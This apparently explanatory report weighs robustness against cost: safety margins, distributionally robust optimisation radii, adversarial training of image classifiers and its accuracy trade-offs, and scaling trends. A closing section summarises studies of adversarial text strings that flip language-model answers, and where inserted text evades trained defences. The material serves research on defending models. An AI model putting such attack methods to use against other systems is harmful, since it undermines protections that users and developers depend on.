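|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 55.5 |
| 0% | 60% | 83 |
| 47.5% | 90% | 118 |
| 47.5% | 60% | 400 |

Relaxing one assumption multiplies the threshold for extra robustness to be worthwhile by 1.5 or 2, while relaxing both multiplies it by about seven. This is because the benefit depends on the gap between the two models, and relaxing both assumptions shrinks that gap from both ends.

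Robust accuracy measured in a laboratory may be a poor estimate of the two shares, because laboratory testers often have full knowledge of the model and most fraudsters know much less. Both models may do well against clumsy attackers, in which case the gap is small even if the laboratory found a large one.

On the other hand, *p* tends to rise once attacks begin to succeed, because a fraudster who finds a disguise that works will use it again and perhaps sell it. A bank that measures *p* before anyone has found a working disguise will therefore underestimate what hardening is worth. Raff and colleagues allow for different rates of attack on different kinds of model (a model for internal use attracts fewer attacks than one that screens customers), but they treat each rate as fixed.

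### How large a margin to buy

Often a developer can buy a little robustness or a lot, and has to decide where to stop. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model to fly delivery drones and approves it for wind of up to 10 metres per second. Let *S* be the amount by which the strongest gust in a drone's working life exceeds that limit. With a margin of *m*, the drone can handle gusts of up to 10 + *m*. Each extra metre per second costs *k*, and a drone that meets a stronger gust than it can handle crashes, at a loss of *L*. The company wants to minimise

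$$k\,m+L\cdot P(S>m).$$

At the best margin, the last small addition costs exactly as much as it saves, so *k* = *L f*(*m*), where *f* is the probability density of *S*. Suppose *S* follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that the chance of exceeding *m* is *e*<sup>−*m*/μ</sup>. Solving for *m* gives

$$m^{*}=\mu\,\ln\frac{L}{k\mu}$$

as long as *L* is larger than *k*μ. Otherwise no margin is worth buying.

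Suppose μ is 2 metres per second, *k* is $1,000 and *L* is $200,000. The best margin is then 2 ln 100, or 9.2 metres per second, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of a crash. Every additional μ ln 2 of margin, or 0.69μ, halves the remaining chance of a crash. Doubling the cost of a crash justifies exactly one more halving, so the best margin grows by only 1.4 metres per second in this example.

A rough estimate is therefore good enough for the stakes, and also for the chance that the wind ever exceeds the approved limit. If only one drone in ten ever meets such wind, *L* in the formula falls to a tenth of its value, but the best margin only halves, from 9.2 to 4.6. The typical severity, μ, matters more. Doubling it raises the margin from 9.2 to 15.6. A company with a limited research budget would do better to measure how strong gusts get than to refine its estimate of what a crash costs.

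All this depends on the exponential distribution, in which extreme gusts become rare very quickly. Many natural and economic quantities behave differently, as Kurtz and van Parys (2026) point out in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. The chance of exceeding a value *x* falls roughly like a power of *x*, so extremes stay fairly likely. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of exceeding *m* is (1 + *m*/2)<sup>−2</sup>, which also has a mean of 2. The best margin is now

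$$m^{*}=2\left[\left(\frac{L}{k}\right)^{1/3}-1\right].$$

For a loss of $200,000, this gives a margin of 9.7 metres per second, hardly more than before. But doubling the loss now adds 3 metres per second instead of 1.4, and making it 100 times as large raises the margin to 52 metres per second instead of 18.

The company would struggle to tell from its records which distribution it faces. Both give about an 8 per cent chance that the strongest gust exceeds the limit by 5 metres per second. For an excess of 20 metres per second, the chance is one in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and one in 121 under the heavy-tailed one. Doorn and Hansson raised the same problem about test data on materials. The company can ignore the problem when the stakes are low, because both distributions lead to about the same margin, but when the stakes are very high, the margin depends largely on which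 distribution it chooses.

So far the margin has cost only money. But robustness can also make ordinary performance worse, and this changes the calculation in a more basic way. Suppose a drone trained for violent gusts overcorrects in a light breeze, so that each extra metre per second of margin adds 0.1 percentage points to its chance of crashing in ordinary weather. The company now minimises

$$k\,m+L\left[P(S>m)+0.001\,m\right]$$

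and the best margin satisfies *f*(*m*) = 0.001 + *k*/*L*. As the loss from a crash grows, *k*/*L* shrinks towards zero, but the 0.001 stays. The margin therefore approaches a cap instead of growing for ever. The table gives the best margin in metres per second for each case.

| Loss from a crash | Exponential | Heavy-tailed | Exponential, with ordinary crashes | Heavy-tailed, with ordinary crashes |
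|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| $400,000 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| $2 million | 13.8 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| $20 million | 18.4 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 17.7 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 12.4 | 18.0 |

Adding margin beyond 12.4 metres per second (or 18 with the heavy tail) is over-hardening, because it causes more crashes than it prevents. High stakes don't justify it, since the same stakes apply to the crashes that the margin causes. This limit exists only because both kinds of crash are equally bad. If overcorrecting only made deliveries a little late, rising stakes would still justify a larger margin.

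### Preparing for some things to go wrong, but not all at once

The drone example has one uncertain quantity, but many decisions depend on hundreds. Preparing for all of them to turn out as badly as possible is safe, but it usually means giving up far too much profit or progress toward some other goal. Bertsimas and Sim (2004) call this loss the "price" in *The Price of Robustness*, and they worked out how much smaller it is when a decision-maker prepares for only some of the quantities to turn out badly.

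Suppose a firm has to hire a lorry for 200 parcels. Each parcel weighs 20 kilograms according to its label, but the true weight may be up to 2 kilograms more or less. The labels add up to 4,000 kilograms, and the worst case is 4,400. Bertsimas and Sim introduce a budget Γ, the number of parcels that may be as heavy as possible at the same time. In general, for quantities *x*<sub>j</sub> with expected weights *a*<sub>j</sub>, possible deviations *d*<sub>j</sub> and a limit *b*, the decision has to satisfy

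$$\sum_j a_j x_j+\max_{|J|\le\Gamma}\;\sum_{j\in J} d_j\,|x_j|\;\le\;b.$$

The second sum adds the deviations of the Γ items that would do the most damage. The firm trusts the labels if Γ = 0 and prepares for the worst case if Γ = 200.

If the deviations are independent and as likely to be up as down, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2*n*), where *n* is the number of uncertain quantities. To keep that chance below 1 per cent with 200 parcels, the firm needs

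$$\Gamma=\sqrt{2\times200\times\ln 100}\approx43.$$

It can therefore hire a lorry rated for 4,086 kilograms instead of 4,400. The margin shrinks from 10 per cent of the load to about 2 per cent, because heavy and light parcels mostly cancel out. Even this margin is larger than necessary, because the formula gives only an upper bound on the chance of overloading the lorry. If every parcel were off by the full 2 kilograms, and equally likely to be too heavy or too light, that chance would be closer to 0.1 per cent.

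Again, a tenfold cut in the permitted chance, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, raises Γ only from 43 to 53. The saving is much smaller when there are few parcels. With 20 parcels, Γ is about 14, or two thirds of them, whereas with 2,000 it is 136, or 7 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that the deviations are independent, which Pai's calculation for the aircraft sign also made. If somebody weighed all the parcels on the same faulty scale, they could all be 2 kilograms too heavy, and a budget of 43 would be little help. A new X-ray scanner creates the same problem because it alters every film in the same way. The hospital then in effect faces one uncertain quantity instead of 200. With *n* = 1, the formula gives a budget of 3, which is more than the single possible deviation, so the hospital has to prepare for the worst case.

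### Setting the radius in distributionally robust optimisation

When a change affects the data as a whole, it makes more sense to ask how far the entire distribution might move. This is the idea behind distributionally robust optimisation. In the version that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) developed in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the developers start from their training sample and draw a ball around it that contains every distribution within a distance *r*. They then choose the decision *x* with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in the ball:

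$$\min_{x}\;\max_{Q:\;W(Q,\hat P_N)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{cost}(x,\xi)\big]$$

Here *P̂*<sub>N</sub> is the sample of *N* examples, *Q* is a possible true distribution and ξ is a single case drawn from *Q*. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 3 if every photograph in a collection gets 3 units darker, and also if half of them get 6 units darker and the rest stay the same. The radius *r* is therefore a margin that covers small changes to every case or larger changes to a few.

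One statistical method is to make the radius *r* large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. The worst-case expected cost within the ball is then an upper limit on the real expected cost, with the same confidence, as *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains. The paper also covers radii that a model predicts for each situation, and adds a safety margin to the radius in case the prediction is wrong.

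Kurtz and van Parys show how such a guarantee works in the simpler case of estimating an average. If the data have thin tails and a spread of σ, the average of *N* measurements lies within

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a spread of 10, 100 measurements and 95 per cent confidence, this is 2.7. With 400 measurements it is 1.4, so four times the data halve the radius. Heavy tails make data less useful, and in a bad case halving the radius can take eight times as many measurements. If somebody has corrupted a fixed share of the data, part of the radius never goes away, however much data the developers collect.

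Such a radius covers the error from having a limited sample. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that, for its own method, the radius needed shrinks towards zero as the calibration data and the number of simulated scenarios grow. That is reasonable if the future resembles the sample. But a hospital with a million films from its old scanner would get a radius near zero, even though those films reveal little about its new scanner. The hospital needs an additional margin for misjudged conditions, and has to set its size using other evidence, such as data on how much earlier changes of scanner shifted the distribution.

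The theoretical radius can also be too large. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the formulas may contain constants that are unknown in practice, and they can be overly conservative when data is limited. Kurtz and van Parys think the problem is worst for modern machine learning. A neural network's predictions are often accurate, but the best provable bound on its error may be many times larger than its typical error, and a ball large enough to cover that bound makes the robust decision practically useless.

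### Why too large a radius gives poor decisions

A larger ball contains more distributions, including some that will never occur. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) warns that the worst cases often drift from realistic data into meaningless noise. The decision then protects against that noise and depends less and less on the data.

In an example by Kurtz and van Parys, a company chooses where to put a delivery hub to minimise the average squared distance to its customers. If it trusts its data, it puts the hub at the customers' average location. As the radius grows, the best robust location moves towards the geometric centre of the whole region. Once the radius is large enough, the hub sits exactly at the centre, even if nearly all the customers live in one corner.

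In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) studied models that predict a quantile, such as the number of hospital beds that will be enough on 90 per cent of days. They proved that making such a model robust is equivalent to penalising large coefficients, the numbers that set how strongly each input affects the prediction. The penalty is proportional to the radius, so a large enough radius shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and the hospital gets much the same forecast in January as in July.

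Hsieh and Gan (2026) measured the effect with investment decisions in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*. In a simulation with 10 assets, they computed portfolios from samples of 10, 100 or 500 days and tested each on fresh data, repeating this 500 times. As the radius grew, the portfolios' average growth rose to a peak and then fell. Reliability, the chance that a portfolio did at least as well as the method had guaranteed, kept rising, but at large radii it was high mainly because the method guaranteed so little.

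They also tested the method on real prices for 475 shares and a risk-free asset from 2021 to 2025, using each month's daily returns to compute the portfolio for the following month. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the return above the risk-free rate divided by how much returns fluctuate, so higher is better.

| Radius | Value of $100 after five years | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
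| 0 (no robustness) | $618 | 0.95 | 38% |
| 0.0001 | $577 | 0.93 | 38% |
| 0.001 | $381 | 0.76 | 38% |
| 0.01 | $464 | 1.11 | 27% |
| 0.1 | $210 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 1 | $181 | 0.63 | 20% |
| Equal shares of everything | $183 | 0.63 | 20% |

At a radius of 1, the method did almost exactly as well as buying equal amounts of every share and holding them, which requires no data. A radius of 0.01 gave the best return for the risk, but an investor who cared only about returns would have preferred no robustness, and one who feared large losses would have preferred the largest radius. The results don't follow a smooth curve, since 0.001 did worse than the radii tested on either side of it. The test covered one historical period and only shares with complete price records for it, so it doesn't justify recommending 0.01 for the next five years, and Hsieh and Gan don't do so.

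*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated investments. Its main method did about equally well across moderate radii and worse at larger ones. A more conventional comparison method got worse with every increase in the radius.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) tested decisions that had to meet a requirement with a probability of 90 per cent, using samples of only 20. Radii of 0.3 or more met that target on average, and the paper advises making the radius as large as possible. It scored decisions by their probability of meeting the requirement, which corresponds to reliability in Hsieh and Gan's simulation. But the result that the method could guarantee worsened steeply as the radius grew. The advice therefore suits a decision-maker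 who has to meet the requirement however much the guaranteed result worsens, and few developers are in that position.

### Avoiding a single radius

Varshney's second formula minimises regret, which compares each decision with the best one possible under the same conditions. Kurtz and van Parys found that this can backfire. In their example, the hub location with the smallest maximum regret did worse than the location chosen without accounting for uncertainty, both when the data were right and in the worst case at every radius. Regret also counts missed opportunities in unusually favourable conditions, so minimising it can mean giving up protection to take advantage of those conditions.

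Their own method instead compares a decision's worst case with the best possible worst case at each radius in a range, then chooses the decision that makes the largest gap as small as possible. The developers don't have to commit to one radius. If the largest gap is still big, they learn that no single decision does well over the whole range.

In that situation, it may be better to let the decision change with the conditions. The National Academies warn that a single robust model may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, and suggest research on combining robustness with adaptation, for example by switching between several models. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, use driving in fog to compare the two approaches. A robust driver goes slowly however thick the fog is. An adaptive driver checks the visibility and adjusts the fog lights to match. Adapting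 wastes less time on clear days, but a driver who can't judge the visibility still has to go slowly.

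## What each further gain in robustness costs in computing and accuracy

A model usually can't detect a deliberate attack, because the altered pixels look ordinary. It therefore can't save more careful processing for the attacked images, and developers have to make it robust on every image. They usually do this with adversarial training, which takes far more computing than ordinary training and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. The calculations in the previous section treated the extra computing and the loss of accuracy as fixed, but in practice both increase steeply with the amount of robustness developers want.

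Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and frog. Researchers usually attack its 10,000 test images with ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program shows the model a batch of images, calculates a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers (the loss), and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. Adversarial training does the same with altered images, chosen to make the loss as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

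$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and δ is the alteration, which may change each pixel *i* by at most ε. The attacker chooses δ to solve the inner maximisation, and the developer chooses θ to solve the outer minimisation. Distributionally robust optimisation has the same form, but its worst case is a shift in the whole distribution rather than a separate alteration of each image.

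Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approaches it in small steps:

1. It starts with a random alteration within the limit.
2. It calculates, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. It moves every pixel a fixed small amount in that direction.
4. It pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
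5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually ten times, and then trains the model on the result.

With ε = 8, a typical step is 2 units of brightness. Ten such steps can move a pixel across its whole permitted range, with a few left over to reverse direction as the other pixels change.

Earlier defences often searched for an attack in only one step, which produces a weaker attack. To test a longer search, Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other attacks of the same general kind will seldom do much better, although it can't rule out a rare alteration that the search missed. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest attacks. It also needed a much larger network than ordinary classification does, because the boundary between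 two classes has to avoid the whole neighbourhood of each image, not just the image.

The attack steps account for most of the extra computing. A convenient unit is the forward pass, which means running an image through the network once. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about two more units, so an ordinary training iteration costs 3. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the cost of an adversarial one:

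| Part of the iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| One pass on the original image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with one pass forward and a cheaper one back to the pixels | 20 |
| Passes on the original and altered images to calculate the loss | 2 |
| Working backwards through both to adjust the parameters | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An adversarial iteration therefore takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. With a single attack step, the same count gives 9 passes, three times the ordinary number, but the model would train against a much weaker attacker.

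### Why ordinary accuracy falls

The extra computing would be acceptable if the resulting model were better at everything. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple case in which no model can be both as robust and as accurate as possible. The case is easy to adapt to the X-ray model.

Suppose a chest X-ray contains one strong sign of pneumonia, such as a visible opacity, that indicates the correct diagnosis for 95 per cent of patients. Its value is +1 or −1. The X-ray also contains 10,000 faint signs, such as slight differences in texture. Each has an average value of +0.03 in sick patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, but its standard deviation is 1, so it is nearly useless alone. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the average three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A model that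 relies on this average is right for about 99.9 per cent of patients.

If an attacker can change every sign by up to 0.06, the strong sign hardly changes, but the average of the faint signs drops from +0.03 to −0.03. The model that relied on that average is then wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time.

On untouched films, the strong sign and the faint signs disagree for about 5 per cent of patients, nearly always because the strong sign is misleading. On attacked films, they disagree for about 95 per cent, because the attacker has reversed the faint signs. When the signs disagree, the films look the same in both cases, so no model can distinguish them. Following the faint signs instead of the strong one raises ordinary accuracy by 5 percentage points but lowers robust accuracy by 95. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 95 per cent therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

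Tsipras and colleagues proved this as a general limit. If the strong sign is right with probability *p* and the model's ordinary error rate is δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With *p* = 0.95, a model with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. If ordinary accuracy is 96 per cent, the limit on robust accuracy is 76 per cent. A model that uses only the strong sign gets 95 per cent on both. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is in the films themselves.

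On real images, they found that adversarial training could even raise ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, because the altered copies serve as additional examples. With more training data, the robust models became less accurate than those trained normally.

Papers on robust models seldom report what an undefended model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers. The 98 models hardened against the usual CIFAR-10 attack were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, which gets 99.5 per cent of images right. Part of that gap comes from using older network designs. Against undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection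 of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, at half the perturbation size, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

About half of Bunzel's design comparisons use a related network because no published figure exists for the exact one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss to 14 points and leaves the main CIFAR-10 figure almost unchanged. A hardened model was more accurate than its undefended counterpart in only two cases, both by less than half a point.

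### A dial between accuracy and robustness

Developers don't have to accept whatever balance adversarial training happens to produce. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES that lets them choose. It starts from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the image wrong even before anyone alters it, or it may get the image right but by so little that an alteration within ε changes the answer. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term in the loss:

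$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+w\,\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the original image *x*. The second, weighted by *w*, penalises any difference between the model's answers to *x* and to *x′*, the most damaging altered version of *x*. The model trains almost as usual when *w* is near zero, but if *w* is very large, the easiest solution is to give every image the same answer.

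The table shows the CIFAR-10 results as Zhang and colleagues raised the weight. The last column gives the points of ordinary accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained since the previous row.

| Weight *w* | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 91.3% | – |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | 89.6% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 44.7% | 87.0% | 0.37 |
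| 2 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 49.7% | 83.8% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 50.3% | 82.9% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 81.7% | 3.0 |

Each point of robust accuracy gained in the last step lowers ordinary accuracy about 19 times as much as a point gained in the first. The last gain, 0.4 points, is hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs. These figures come from small networks from 2019 and are used here to show how the trade-off steepens. Later networks do much better on both measures. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same method raised robust accuracy from 91.1 to 95.7 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

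Despite these diminishing returns, each model in the table is harder to fool than the one above it. A step does harm only when the mistakes it adds outweigh the ones it prevents, which depends on how the model will be used. If 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the break-even condition from the previous section justifies the first step when a mistake on an attack is at least 15.5 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. The last step requires a ratio of about 300. A company whose ratio is 50 should stop partway down the table, even though further steps would still increase robust accuracy.

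### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The example of the faint signs proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that photographs of horses and ships have one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that such photographs don't.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets, taking the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.21 apart. An attacker is usually limited to changing each pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, which isn't enough to move any of these images even halfway to one from a different class.

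When classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier must exist. One such classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible unaltered image. If an attacker changes a horse image by 0.1, the result is still within 0.1 of a horse image and at least 0.11 from any image of another class, so the answer stays the same. The classes in the artificial example aren't separated this way, because the faint signs vary so widely that their values for sick and healthy patients overlap.

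This proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show how to build it. Defining the classifier requires every possible image of a horse, while a developer has only those in the training set, and a new photograph of a horse may be nearer to a ship in that set than to any of its horses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the collections, not every image that could occur. They attribute the trade-off to training methods, which make models robust on the training images without making them robust in general. One adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93 per cent of its training images but only 44 per cent of the test images. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent on the training images to 83.5 per cent on the test images.

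If poor generalisation is the cause, standard remedies for it should help, and to some extent they do. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. Both couldn't have improved at once if the models had already been at the limit of what is possible. On CIFAR-10 the improvements were smaller, and with plain adversarial training, robust accuracy fell slightly.

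Tsipras and colleagues and Yang and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Tsipras and colleagues allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for a given dataset, but argued that the most accurate models may still owe their accuracy to fragile features, in which case training a model to ignore those features makes it less accurate. Yang and colleagues show that this loss need not be permanent. A developer who has to release a model this year needs to know how far better methods, more data and more computing can improve both robustness and accuracy.

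### What more computing buys

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, tried to answer this for CIFAR-10 with 238 training runs. They used networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained mostly on 5 million to 100 million artificial photographs. The programs that made these photographs varied in quality. From the results they derived a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With the fitted numbers filled in, it is

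$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The quality score *q* measures how much the artificial images differ statistically from real ones, so 0 is perfect. The best image generator in the study scored 1.65.

Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many training images. Computing is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much. The third term doesn't depend on the size of the network or the training set, so it is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing.

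Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into accuracy. The table applies this line to their formula, assuming that developers split each computing budget optimally between network size and training images. Computing is measured in individual arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Robust accuracy, best generating program | Robust accuracy, perfect artificial images |
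|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

With the best image-generating program, the first tenfold increase in computing adds 2.4 points to robust accuracy and the next adds 1.9. Better images would help more than either increase, but even with perfect images, robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90 per cent. Reaching it would take around 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

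The curve's predictions matched the results well over the range the researchers could test. Their largest run, a network of 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images, used slightly more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations. It reached 93.7 per cent ordinary accuracy and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous best model had reached 71.1 per cent robust accuracy.

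Some of the improvement required no extra computing. The formula showed that earlier developers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computing as an earlier leading network with 267 million parameters, was about a point more robust and took less than a third as much computing to run.

The results also bear on the argument about the trade-off, because ordinary and robust accuracy have both risen a long way since 2019, as Yang and colleagues would expect. That year, a TRADES network had 84.9 per cent ordinary accuracy and 56.6 per cent robust accuracy, the latter measured with a weaker attack. Bunzel lists undefended networks of this general design at 95 to 96 per cent ordinary accuracy, so the most robust models are now perhaps 2 points less accurate than similar undefended models, and about 6 points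 less accurate than the best undefended model. The 2-point gap may be too low, because the robust models were trained on hundreds of millions of additional images that could have improved an undefended model too.

The plateau is much less certain than the early part of the curve. No run came close to it, so estimating it means extending both the formula and the straight line far beyond the data. A second formula, fitted to much the same runs, gives 0.52 instead of 0.48 for the loss that can't be removed, which would lower the plateau to about 87 per cent. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method. A better method would change the numbers and might raise the plateau.

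No such method had appeared on the leaderboard by the middle of 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives a higher AutoAttack score, 75.3 per cent, for a model with an added component called MeanSparse, but RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy found under any attack, including AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a MeanSparse model scores 44.8 per cent under AutoAttack but 42.3 per cent under an attack designed to work around such components, so it ranks behind a 2023 model with 42.7 per cent. Something similar probably explains the order on CIFAR-10.

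### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

A limit of 90 per cent is odd because a change of 8 brightness steps is supposed to be too small to matter to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 altered test images that their best model got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe images, classified each one and gave a confidence level. The three people later classified the original images too.

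On average, people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers recognised it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Most of the others were too ambiguous to identify.

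Assuming people would recognise all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted plateau. Removing the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and the estimate for people from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent.

The agreement between the two limits is suggestive, but the study had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project and knew the collection well. The attack was also designed to fool the model, so the 90.5 per cent doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The invalid images make up only 7.3 per cent of the test set, which would explain most but not all of a 10-point shortfall. The most important finding depends less on precise figures. Some alterations within the usual ε change what a picture shows, but the benchmark still uses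 the original label.

This also exposes a gap in the argument from the distance between classes. No ship or dog in CIFAR-10 lies within 0.031 of a horse, but an attacker can use a picture from outside the dataset, and a convincing picture of a dog can exist within 0.031 of one of the horses. The perfect classifier described by Yang and colleagues would wrongly label that picture a horse and still score 100 per cent on the benchmark.

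Up to the plateau, each further point of robust accuracy mainly takes more to achieve than the last. Close to the plateau, a higher score can mean a worse model, because the only way to improve on the invalid images is to keep the original answer when a person would change it. More computing can't remove this harm, which may also begin before the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker ten-step attack used in training had already turned into something between a horse and a dog. A model trained on that image learns to answer "horse", and it is unknown how often training produces such images.

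### Language models

Hardening a language model involves similar trade-offs, although attackers can change a text in more ways than they can change a pixel. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, mainly on yes-or-no tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string of text chosen to change the model's answer.

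Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack that nearly always fooled the smallest model fooled the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. But on spam, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to fool.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total. Adversarial training had diminishing returns, but accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike on CIFAR-10. These tasks only involved sorting text into two classes, so the results can't show whether a chatbot would become less useful.

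Attackers can also use more computing, so a defender needs to know how much more computing an attack requires after each increase in training. If doubling the computing for adversarial training forces an attacker to use 1.4 times as much to keep a 2 per cent success rate, for example, the attacker gains when both sides double their computing. Howe and colleagues found that this multiple was below 2 for every model size they studied, so attacks would slowly become more successful against a defender who only matched the attacker's increases. Larger models started from a better position, however, and the researchers think that defence could come to require less computing than attack if this trend continues. This is a projection, because their models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

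Robustness also carried over only partly to new attacks. Models trained against attacks that add text to the end of a message were fairly robust when the text came slightly earlier, especially the larger models. None stayed reliably robust when the text came at the beginning.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, asked how large a model has to be to withstand a given threat. They studied a simplified language model that learns a numerical task from *n* examples in its prompt. The threat is a shift of size ρ in the kind of task it meets, measured by the Wasserstein distance. They proved that the shift adds at most

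$$C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to the model's expected error, apart from a small term that shrinks as *n* grows. Here *m* is a measure of the model's capacity, *d* is the number of quantities in the task, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are constants. From the first term they concluded that the shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so twice the tolerance takes four times the capacity. In simulations, the smallest sufficient capacity was close to 6.4 + 58.8ρ². That is 21 for a shift of 0.5 and 65 for a shift of 1. Here, raising the safety factor from 1 to 2 would roughly triple the size of the model.

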